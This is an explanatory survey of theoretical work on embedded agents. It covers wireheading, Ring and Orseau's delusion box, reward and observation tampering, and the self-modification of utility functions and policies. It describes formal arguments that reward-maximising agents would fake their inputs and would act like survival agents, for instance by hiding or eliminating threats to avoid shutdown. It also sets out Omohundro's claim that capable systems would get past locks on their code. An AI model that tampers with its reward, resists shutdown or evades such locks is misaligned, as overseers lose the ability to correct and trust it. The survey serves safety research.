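# Can Embedded Agents Modify Their Own Reward Signal and World Model?

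## What it means for an agent to be part of its environment

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. Every physical robot is embedded, and so is every program on a real computer. The agent's processor, memory, sensors and the code that computes its reward are in the same world as the things it works on, and its actions may affect them. Most of the mathematical theory of agents instead places the agent outside the environment and connects the two by fixed channels, one for the agent's actions and one for the information it receives.

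A robot that learns from reward may be able to score well without doing its job if it can reach the part that produces its reward. Researchers call this wireheading. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) traces the name to experiments in the 1950s in which an electrode in a rodent's brain stimulated "reward" directly. An agent's goals, memory and beliefs about the world are also physical, and an action that changes any of them may change everything the agent does afterwards.

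### The cycle of action, observation and reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, describes the agent and its environment as taking turns. At each step, the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. For a cleaning robot, the actions are commands such as "drive forward" or "start the brush", the observation is the latest camera image, and the reward might be 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it is not. The agent's history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far.

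The agent in this model is smaller than the robot. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count the motors, the sensing hardware and the computation of the reward as part of the environment, even though the reward is computed inside the robot. Their rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, and since the reward defines the task, its computation "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is usually easy to arrange in a simulated game, but engineers have to build a physical machine to meet this requirement, and the machine may not meet it.

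*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines two more terms in a way that suits questions about tampering. A policy is the rule that maps each possible history to the next action. A utility function gives each history a score, here between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises reward is a special case, in which the utility of a history is the last reward in it. Other utility functions can also depend on the agent's actions, so a designer could, for instance, give no credit for a clean-looking image that follows the command "cover the camera".

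Agents that run for a long time need some way to add up scores over the future. The usual one is discounting: each step counts for a little less than the step before, by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is

*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, and a score of 1 received ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

The agent does not know which future will follow from an action. It has a belief, which assigns a probability to each thing it might observe next, and it judges an action by the average over those possibilities. For a history *h* and an action *a* this expected value is

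Q(*h*, *a*) = E[ *u*(*h*′) + γ V(*h*′) ]

where *h*′ is the history one step longer, *u*(*h*′) is its utility, V(*h*′) is the expected value of carrying on from there, and E stands for the average under the agent's belief. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q at every history.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this scheme to its limit. It starts with every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those whose output disagrees with the history so far. Each remaining program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so an extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations dominate. To plan up to a horizon, AIXI alternates between averaging over what it might observe, using those weights, and choosing its best action in response. It then takes the first action of the best plan. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant,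 2019) notes that under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation, so it appears in none of the worlds it considers, which are all computable.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic, and use two characters to contrast them with embedded agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her choice of action is a fact about that world. Her mind is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it, and her brain is made of the same sort of matter as everything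 around her.

Demski and Garrabrant use this contrast to identify four features of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of the environment. They warn against treating these features as separate. An agent can improve itself, for example, because it has parts that can be rearranged. The resemblance of parts matters most for tampering. The memory cell that holds the robot's reward is as physical as the dirt on the floor, so an arm or a line of code that can move the dirt may also be able to alter the cell.

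A dualistic description can still be correct for an agent inside the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) shows when this can happen. Its model world resembles Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a patch of cells, some for input, some for output and some for internal state. The paper proves that if, over some number of steps, outside influence reaches the internal cells only through the input cells, the patch is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations and sends out actions. A robot that opens its own casing and rewires its memory breaks this condition, because a cause has reached its internal state without passing through its sensors.

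Agents can be embedded to different degrees. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, distinguish an agent that only shares storage with its environment from one that relies on the environment for all its computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that the second model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Most results on tampering assume a weaker form of embedding. Majha and colleagues call an agent partially embedded if its actions can influence at least one thing besides the external state of the world, such as its observations, reward or beliefs, while the rest of the standard model still holds.

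An agent can be part of its environment without having beliefs that include itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes embedded agents that do have such beliefs. They hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and they predict their own next action along with their next observation. A rough approximation of AIXI running on a laptop does neither. It reasons as though it were outside the world, even though the chip it runs on is part of the world and can be destroyed.

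### Two meanings of a fixed architecture

An agent's architecture can be called fixed in two senses, and neither rules out every kind of change. In the first sense, the agent's code stays the same throughout its life, while its memory, learned parameters and inputs vary. In the second, nothing in the world is able to overwrite the code. A robot whose software sits on an ordinary disk that nobody happens to edit has a fixed architecture only in the first sense, because its code could be overwritten even though it never is.

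In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau first study an agent whose code nothing can modify. They show that it can still directly control its inputs through an imagined device they call a delusion box. They then place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read it and write to it. The code is still executed by an external, infinitely fast device that is out of the environment's reach. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the same feature in earlier models of self-modification, where the agent changes its program but the hardware that runs it is unalterable.

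In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proves that a certain optimal agent will not choose to modify itself if, among other conditions, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. The proof does not apply to a robot whose code another process can edit. Making the code unalterable would not protect the data it works on. Orseau and Ring observe in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can modify it. That memory holds the agent's history, learned values and beliefs.

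The formal definition does not count learning as self-modification, even though a program that learns seems to change itself all the time. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation, estimating the total reward to expect. Suppose that in the hallway the robot's entry for "drive on" is 0.3 and its entry for "start the brush" is 0.2, so it drives on. Later it tries the brush as an experiment, receives a reward of 1, and moves the brush entry halfway towards 1, to 0.6 (ignoring future rewards for simplicity). Because the brush now has the higher entry, the robot brushes the hallway from then on.

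Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a function of the whole history, so the agent's behaviour has changed under the same policy. The update rule computes the table from that history, and the same function gives "drive on" for the short history and "start the brush" for the longer one. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning and its relative SARSA follow a single policy throughout. In their model of self-modification, an action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy that will select the next action. An agent that always chooses its present policy is non-modifying.

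Suppose the robot finds and runs a maintenance command that writes 100 into the "drive on" entry. From then on, it acts differently from how the original function prescribes for the same history, which makes this a self-modification. Everitt and colleagues also count a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, because the rover has changed its own future policy, whether or not it planned the damage.

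The line depends on how one describes the system. One could define a larger function that includes the effect of the maintenance command and call it the fixed policy. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates the changes that the designer's learning rule makes to the table from changes made in other ways. Hibbard treats beliefs similarly, since updating a model of the environment from new observations is already part of the standard framework.

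### Six places where an action can interfere

The map by Majha and colleagues lists six parts that an action might reach, and the cleaning robot can illustrate all of them. A camera and its software turn the scene in front of the robot into an image. The software is the observation function, and the image is the observation. A second routine, the belief-update function, uses the images to estimate where the dirt is, and this estimate is the belief. A third routine, the reward function, computes a number that is sent to the learning algorithm as the reward signal. An action can corrupt any of these three outputs after it is produced, or corrupt the routine that produces it.

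Whether an agent gains reward by interfering with a part of the system depends on how the parts are connected, particularly on what the reward function takes as input. Majha and colleagues draw each arrangement as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. If no path of arrows leads from a part to the reward, the agent gains no reward by corrupting that part.

| Part | What the robot does | Reward from the true state | Reward from observations | Reward from beliefs |
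|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Writes the highest possible number into the memory cell that holds its reward | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Reward function | Edits the routine so that every floor scores the maximum | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Observation | Replaces the camera image with a picture of a clean floor | No gain | Pays | Pays only if the picture deceives the belief-update function |
| Observation function | Alters the camera software so that every scene comes out clean | No gain | Pays | Pays only if the images deceive the belief-update function |
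| Belief | Writes "the floor is clean" into the memory that holds its estimate | No gain | No gain | Pays |
| Belief-update function | Replaces the routine with one that takes any image as proof of a clean floor | No gain | No gain | Pays |

Engineers cannot directly build the reward in the true-state column, although it looks the safest. As Majha and colleagues point out, a reward function has access only to sensor readings, not to the floor itself. In practice, the reward therefore depends on an observation that the robot may be able to corrupt. For example, a robot that loses points for seeing dirt can do well by blocking its sensors.

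Computing the reward from beliefs prevents that trick. An agent with a sound belief-update function does not conclude from a dark image that the dirt has gone, so covering the lens earns nothing. A convincing fake image might still work, since observations still shape the beliefs that determine the reward. The agent can also now raise its reward by tampering with the belief or the routine that updates it, which would have earned nothing before. Majha and colleagues consider it unclear whether exact Bayesian updating, the rule that probability theory prescribes for learning from evidence, rules this out. Their example is a robot that updates perfectly but can also find the memory address where the result is stored and replace it with something more rewarding. They simulated the first four of the six routes in small gridworlds.

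The word "pays" in the table applies only if the agent is trying to maximise the reward it will actually receive. A robot that instead judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing by editing that function, because a dirty floor is still bad by the current function, even if the edited one would score it highly.

The map also doesn't show which changes are bad. Majha and colleagues adopt a definition under which an agent is wireheading whenever it acts on anything other than the external state. They concede that this may include desirable cases, such as an agent that improves how it collects observations. A robot that wipes its own lens seems to be one. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Africa and Ting tie wireheading more closely to reward, defining it as interference with how the reward is computed or observed. They treat it as one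 kind of reward hacking, the wider practice of exploiting flaws in a reward. A robot that earns a point for each gram of dust, and so empties its bag and sweeps up the same dust again, is hacking its reward without tampering with any of the six parts. The distinction matters in practice because a better-specified reward would stop this robot, whereas wireheading, in Africa and Ting's view, calls for agents that do not and cannot control their reward signals.

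### Ability, incentive and behaviour

Discussions of tampering often conflate three questions: whether an agent can make a given change, whether it has a reason to, and whether a trained agent would actually do so. Evidence on one may not answer the others.

Whether an agent can modify itself depends on its hardware, permissions and actuators. Everitt and colleagues expect that any embedded agent with versatile actuators will in principle be able to do so, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to discover how. In their formal work they go further and assume the agent can make any modification at any time. They deliberately overstate what real machines can do, because if an agent with unlimited access to its own workings leaves them alone, a less capable agent of the same design will too.

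Whether an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward depends on what it maximises. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that tampering is the only rational course for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously, and that the mere prospect of tampering later would give it a motive to preserve itself and deceive its operators now. Everitt and colleagues find the possibility of self-modification harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and evaluates them with its current utility function. These claims can both be true because the first concerns an agent that pursues the reward signal, while the second concerns one that pursues whatever its present utility function describes. It is therefore risky to generalise about what "a rational agent" would do to its own reward without specifying which kind of agent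 is meant.

Training need not produce an agent that maximises the reward it was trained on. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward, so an agent might not tamper even when tampering would increase its reward. Turner confines the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives and do not plan with a model of the world. The opposite can also happen, with an agent tampering more than the reward-maximising policy would. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents an easy action that reset the internal needs on which part of their reward depended. The best available policy would have used this action once or twice and still finished the task, but agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without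 the action.

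## Changing the reward and observations that reach the agent

Suppose engineers store a cleaning robot's program on a chip that nothing can rewrite. Before the camera's images reach the chip, they pass through a small programmable device that corrects their colours. If the robot can reprogram that device, it can choose what it sees without changing its code, its utility function or its rule for forming beliefs.

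Ring and Orseau model this situation with a delusion box, which gives an ideal agent full control over its own inputs. They find that whether the agent uses this control depends on what it is trying to maximise.

### How the delusion box works

The model splits the environment in two. The inner environment is the ordinary world, with the floor and the dirt in it. The delusion box stands between this world and the agent, and every observation passes through it. The agent's action at step *t* also has two parts, a program *d* for the box and an action *a*ᵉ on the inner environment:

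*a*ₜ = ⟨*d*ₜ, *a*ₜᵉ⟩

The inner environment reacts to *a*ᵉ and produces an output *o*ᵉ. The box runs the agent's program on that output, and the agent observes the result:

*o*ₜ = *d*ₜ(*o*ₜᵉ)

At the start, the box runs a program that passes everything on unchanged, so the robot sees the floor as it is. If the robot sends the box the program "output a picture of a clean floor", it sees a clean floor whatever the brush is doing. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot react to it. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have these two parts, and has to discover the box like anything else about the world. Ring and Orseau intend the box to represent any such shortcut, including an agent reprogramming the hardware that produces its reward.

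They compare four agents that all pick the action with the highest expected value. Each has a belief ρ about which computer program is generating its observations, and ρ(*h*) is the total weight it initially gave to the programs that would produce the history *h*. The agents differ in how they score a history and how much weight they give each future step.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on future steps |
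|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward contained in the latest observation | 1 for each step up to a fixed horizon *m*, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and 0 otherwise | Halves with each further step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest observation, 0 otherwise | 1 for each step up to *m*, then 0 |
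| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), so that a history scores better the less probable it was at the outset | 1 for the step exactly *m* steps ahead, 0 for all others |

All four utilities depend on observations as they come out of the box. None of them refers directly to the floor.

### When a reward-maximising agent is sure to use the box

The reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can send the box a program that replaces every reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it gives to the box existing. Let *r* be the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

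If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, it might receive nothing. The expected reward per step from trying is therefore at least

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

If the agent ignores the box, it earns *r* in a world that has one. In a world without one it might do better than *r*, but never better than 1. The expected reward per step from ignoring the box is therefore at most

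P × *r* + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − *r*)

The agent is sure to use the box once the least it can expect from trying is more than the most it can expect from ignoring it:

P > 1 − P(1 − *r*)

P(2 − *r*) > 1

P > 1 / (2 − *r*)

For an agent that expects no reward from honest work (*r* = 0), the threshold is 0.5. For *r* = 0.5 it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and for *r* = 0.9 it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that expects more reward from honest work needs to be more confident, because the box adds less to its reward and it might still lose everything in the attempt.

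This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It combines the worst case for trying the box with the best case for ignoring it, so the agent may turn to the box well before the condition is met. Suppose the robot can send its program to the box while it keeps sweeping, so that a failed attempt loses no reward. With *r* = 0.5 and P = 0.1, trying the box is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 per step, against 0.5 for not trying, even though P is far below 0.67. Once the box delivers a steady 1, the state of the floor no longer affects the robot's reward, so the robot has no reason to clean.

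Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument holds however the agent forms its beliefs, for any ρ and not only for AIXI's preference for simple programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Ring and Orseau add that this design would not prevent the agent from using the box, since using the box requires no rewrite.

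The argument depends on P becoming large enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that P is as high as they need, but an agent left to learn by itself might not reach that point. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its initial beliefs. Such an agent could work next to a delusion box indefinitely without becoming confident that the box was there, and the floor would stay clean only as long as the agent remained ignorant of it.

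### Agents that pursue goals, predictions or knowledge

A goal-seeking agent has no reward to replace, but it can fake the observations that count as success. Let *n* be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and *l* the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. Because the weight halves with each step, success after *n* steps is worth 2^(−*n*), so programming the box to produce the right sequence is worth at least P × 2^(−*n*). Honest work is worth at most 2^(−*l*), even if it is certain to succeed. The agent is therefore sure to use the box once

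P > 2^(*n* − *l*)

Suppose the robot's goal is to see one image of a clean floor, and cleaning the floor takes ten steps. Then *n* = 1 and *l* = 10, so the threshold is 2^(−9), or about 0.002, and a suspicion of one in five hundred is enough reason to use the box. If cleaning takes two steps, the threshold rises to 0.5. If it takes only one, the faked image arrives no sooner than the real one, and the agent has no reason under this argument to use the box.

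A prediction-seeking agent does best when its observations are easy to predict, and the easiest to predict are those it writes itself. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box, which lets it replace its observations, will learn about the box after relatively few mistakes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight on candidate programs, so an agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors while learning that the true environment is *q*, where ρ(*q*) is the weight of *q*. Suppose all the environments containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−10), while the one true environment, which specifies every detail of a house, has a weight of 2^(−1000). The agent then needs about 10 errors to learn that it has a box and about 1,000 to learn how the house works. Long before it understands the house, it can set the box to output a black image forever and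 predict that image correctly every time.

The knowledge-seeking agent instead wants its history to be as improbable as possible, because such a history rules out the most environments. A program it sends to the box cannot help much, since the agent wrote the program and can predict its output. In the example, faked observations rule out none of the environments that contain a box, so ρ(*h*) never falls below 2^(−10). Observations of the actual house also rule out every environment in which the house is different, which can bring ρ(*h*) down towards 2^(−1000). Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box.

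Ring and Orseau compare these behaviours with human drug use. The reward-maximising agent can change its reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so unlike a drug user it continues to reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observation itself, so they stop receiving that information. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to human drug use.

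Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can. Hibbard says in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments for the three agents that use the box are written formally but are not complete proofs. The argument for the knowledge-seeking agent is also limited to a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau only expect the version that has to learn the environment to behave in the same way.

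### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agent could deceive itself without risk, because nothing could harm its code. In Ring and Orseau's second stage, the environment can overwrite that code. The agent's action gains a third part, the code it proposes for its own next version. Along with each observation, the environment returns the code that will actually run next, which may differ from the proposal. The agent is now mortal, because the environment may replace its program with one that no longer pursues its utility.

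For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step at which its code is still the original code and 0 at every other step. They argue that the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent. The reward-maximiser sets the box to give a reward of 1 and leaves it there. After that, its reward is 1 whenever its original code is running and drops to 0 only if something replaces the code. Its reward is then the same as the survival agent's utility, and both agents look the same number of steps ahead.

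The argument assumes that only two programs can ever run, the original agent or a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action and makes the box output 0. Without this restriction, the equivalence could fail. If the environment could install a different program that also kept the box at 1, a reward-maximiser would lose nothing by being replaced, but a survival agent would still need to avoid it. Ring and Orseau also assume that the observation has room for both the faked reward and everything the inner environment sent, so the agent can receive the faked reward and still detect threats. Finally, they assume that the agent already knows its environment, though they think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way.

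The scale of the rewards also matters. Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so the simpleton's 0 is the worst possible outcome. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and the simpleton still received 0, being replaced would be as good as the best outcome the box could give, and the agent would have no reason to protect itself. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove related results with a different formal definition of death. In their account, the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is its estimate of the chance that it will die. They show that shifting the reward scale can turn a suicidal agent into a self-preserving one. In the standard theory, where agents never die, adding the same amount to every reward does not change an agent's preferences.

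Mortality is a harder problem for agents that must blind themselves to use the box. A goal-seeking agent that fills its view with faked images can't see someone coming to switch it off. Ring and Orseau expect it either to look for a safe state and use the box there, or to pursue its goal in the real world. They suggest that it might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may choose the box if pursuing the goal in the real world is dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a cruel dilemma, because watching for danger means receiving observations that it will sometimes fail to predict.

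An agent whose only goal is to survive may pursue it badly because it may stop exploring. In Ring and Orseau's example, one action leaves the agent alone, and another causes the environment to delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. Similarly, a robot might find that a maintenance script briefly wipes its program each time it enters the laundry room. Once it considers this pattern probable enough, it never enters the room again. If somebody removes the script the next day, the robot won't find out, and it may miss something in the room that would have helped it survive.

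Exploring more is dangerous in its own way. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in any computable environment, including those that involve chance. They show that agents which explore enough to have this guarantee end up destroyed or incapacitated. A mortal agent therefore has to leave some things untried, and it can't always know whether those were the dangerous ones.

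### Which of these agents are wireheading

Authors disagree about whether "wireheading" is the right word for all of this. The name comes from experiments in which a rat pressed a bar to stimulate its own brain. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the delusion box a precise analogy to these experiments when the agent maximises reward, because both the rat and the agent act to increase the reward they observe. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds to the rat's wire. Hibbard thinks the box is a natural way to extend the idea to them, but he acknowledges that readers may not accept this extrapolation. His remedy is a utility function that scores the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. He claims that this avoids wireheading, provided one accepts the wider meaning of the term.

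Other authors define wireheading differently. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents like these, reserves the term for reinforcement learners that take control of their reward signal or their sensors, and calls this almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward-maximiser to do. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which proposes an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers want, applies the term to agents that subvert either evidence or reward. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* is mainly about wireheading in which something rewrites the part of memory that stores the utility function. The delusion box leaves that memory unchanged, since it distorts the data before the agent computes any utility. The definition that Majha and colleagues adopt covers all these cases.

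The choice of word can affect what people take to be a solution. On a narrow definition, an agent without a reward signal cannot wirehead, but replacing the reward with a goal does not make an agent safe. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward signal and still uses the delusion box. In the example above, it does so at a far lower level of confidence than any reward-maximiser needs for its own guarantee. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function has no reason to replace that function, as the work on self-modification by Everitt and colleagues shows. A commenter on Heinisch's post therefore went too far in arguing that any physical machine has to compute some measure of success and will always choose to change that measure, whether it is called reward or utility. A second commenter had a better objection to goals and utility functions as a cure, which is that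 a machine has only its sensory data to tell real success from apparent success. The delusion box exploits this weakness by letting the agent change that data.

### How far the knowledge-seeking agent's immunity extends

The knowledge-seeking agent can use the box at any time and may well try it to learn what the box does. But it has no lasting motive to use the box, because an agent learns little from messages it writes to itself. Mortality doesn't change this. The agent has to protect its code to keep learning, but Ring and Orseau argue that it does not become a mere survival agent, since staying intact is not enough to learn something new. Full control over one's inputs therefore does not by itself create a reason to corrupt them. Ring and Orseau conclude from this agent's behavior that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

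But Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that this immunity depends on two conditions: the box's programs can't generate random observations, and the agent can't fully predict the world. If the box could toss coins, it could supply endless improbable histories. The agent's utility is −ρ(*h*), so a single observation that it was certain to receive scores −1, while either result of a fair coin toss scores −0.5. The agent would therefore treat a box full of coin tosses as a rich source of knowledge, although it would learn nothing from them about the house.

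*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) demonstrates the weakness in simulation. Its agents move around a 10-by-10 grid with one dispenser, which gives a reward at random three times in four. Two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent look for unpredictable observations, and one of them scores histories in the way that Ring and Orseau propose. Both stay beside the dispenser because it is the only source of randomness. It keeps them there as a delusion box would, although it was not built as one and does not falsify their observations.

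Later work repaired the utility function so that the agent values an observation by how much it expects the observation to change its beliefs, rather than by how surprising it is. Suppose the robot thinks the dirt is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall. Looking into the kitchen is worth one bit of information, and looking again is worth nothing. To an agent that seeks surprise, every toss of a fair coin is also worth one bit, but to the repaired agent none of them is worth anything, because they don't change its beliefs about the house. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that this agent avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape and does not treat noise as information. By the same reasoning, a delusion box that tossed coins would not attract it. On the simulated grid, where it wandered at random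 once it had nothing left to learn, it explored slightly more than the other two agents, and considerably more when the agents started with a less restrictive model of the grid.

Neither version has an assigned task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, which proposed the design, presents this as an advantage because the agent is fully autonomous and needs no teacher to define its tasks with rewards. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants the agent to do a particular job, such as cleaning floors. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard objects that the agent's utility is too specialised to be a general solution to self-delusion. He does suggest that an agent could start with the knowledge-seeking utility while it learns how its environment works, then switch to the utility function its designers care about.

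An agent that leaves its inputs alone can still do harm. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard warns that knowledge-seeking agents may take what he calls unintended instrumental actions, steps that help with almost any aim, such as protecting themselves, gathering resources and finding out what others would prefer to keep secret. A knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to fake a picture of a clean floor or to clean the floor, but it might read the household's letters or take up the floorboards to see what is underneath.

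## Changing its own utility function or policy

A delusion box changes what an agent observes, but not its goals. An agent that can modify its own code can act more directly by replacing its utility function or the policy that picks its actions. For example, a cleaning robot whose utility function returns 1 when the floor is clean could replace it with one that always returns 1. Whether it would do so depends mainly on whether it judges the change by its current function or the new one.

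### The case for keeping a goal

An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal. If it adopted a different one, its future self would work towards something else, and the present goal would probably suffer. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) builds this reasoning into the design of a machine that may replace even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change will bring more utility, by the old function, than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone keeps open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't automatically take the first improvement it finds. It must also reject any improvement whose benefit it can't prove.

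This rule protects the machine's goal but not its other abilities. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, extends the argument to almost any sufficiently advanced AI system. He calls goal preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a book-loving agent that, if it adopted the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion, would work against its original goal. He also doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by locking the code away, because a capable system that expected to benefit from a change would try to get past the lock. Even if its designers gave it an aversion to changing its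 own code, it could build a second agent to run the modified program.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for instance by assigning utility to the time during which its stored definition is zero. A very large utility function could take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict could deter opponents by adding a preference for costly retaliation to its utility function and showing them the change, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds the case of systems that accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid incarceration. In each case, the agent changes its utility function because doing so has higher expected utility under the present one.

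Hibbard turned part of this argument into a theorem. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, a policy returns both an action and the policy to use next, and the optimal policy π\* picks the pair with the highest value. Proposition 4 shows that π\* always picks itself as the next policy. The proof requires that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, that the discount factor is constant, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

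The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were a strictly better successor than π\*, it would do better after at least one possible next observation. But π\* by definition picks the best available action and successor after every history, so no policy can do better there.

Hibbard's definition lets the agent modify itself only if the change is a strict improvement. When several successors are equally good, the agent stays as it is only because of this requirement. The proposition therefore shows that an optimal agent can choose not to modify itself, but not that every optimal agent will.

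### Actions that choose the next policy

In the model by Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses its next policy as part of each action. In their second version, it chooses its next utility function instead, and its future self acts optimally according to that function.

In the standard setting, an agent that can choose its utility function is no more restricted than one that can choose its policy directly, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would pick and 0 otherwise. A robot could make itself spin in circles forever by adopting a utility function that rewards spinning.

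Even in this generous model, the agent can't turn itself into every possible policy, because there are too many of them. Suppose it could, and let N be the number of policies. Each action includes the choice of a next policy, so there are at least N different histories. A policy specifies an action for every history, so if there are at least two actions, there are at least 2^N policies. But 2^N is always larger than N, even when N is infinite, which contradicts the assumption that there are only N policies.

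Everitt and colleagues avoid the contradiction by giving the agent a set of names, such as all possible computer programs, and letting it choose only policies that have a name. Some policies must then lack one. We can construct such a policy by considering, for each name, the history in which the agent's first action chose that name and the screen then stayed blank. The new policy responds to this history differently from the policy with that name. It differs from every named policy in at least one situation, so it has no name.

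This limit may not prevent the agent from acting well, since Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy. But that name may not be a computer program. AIXI's policy is uncomputable, so an agent that can only adopt policies a program can compute cannot turn itself into AIXI.

### Three ways to value a self-modification

To decide whether to change itself, an agent needs a rule for valuing the change. Everitt and colleagues compare three rules. Below, *u* and π are the agent's current utility function and policy, *u*′ and π′ are those in force after the action, and V(*h*′, π) is the expected value of following π from history *h*′.

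| Agent | Value of action *a* after history *h* | Function that scores the future | Policy expected to act in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ *u*′(*h*′) + γ V(*h*′, π) ] | Whichever one the agent will have by then | Current |
| Ignorant | E[ *u*(*h*′) + γ V(*h*′, π) ] | Current | Current |
| Realistic | E[ *u*(*h*′) + γ V(*h*′, π′) ] | Current | The one the agent will have by then |

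The realistic agent evaluates every future step of its plan with its current utility function, while the hedonistic agent evaluates each step with the utility function it will have at that step.

Theorem 14 states that hedonistic agents have an optimal policy that modifies itself. Let *u*′ be a function that gives 1 to every history. A policy that always selects *u*′ is optimal, whatever else it does in the world. Every future step scores 1, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better because no utility is greater than 1. The table's hedonistic agent doesn't foresee how the change will affect its later behaviour, but the result still holds for a version that does.

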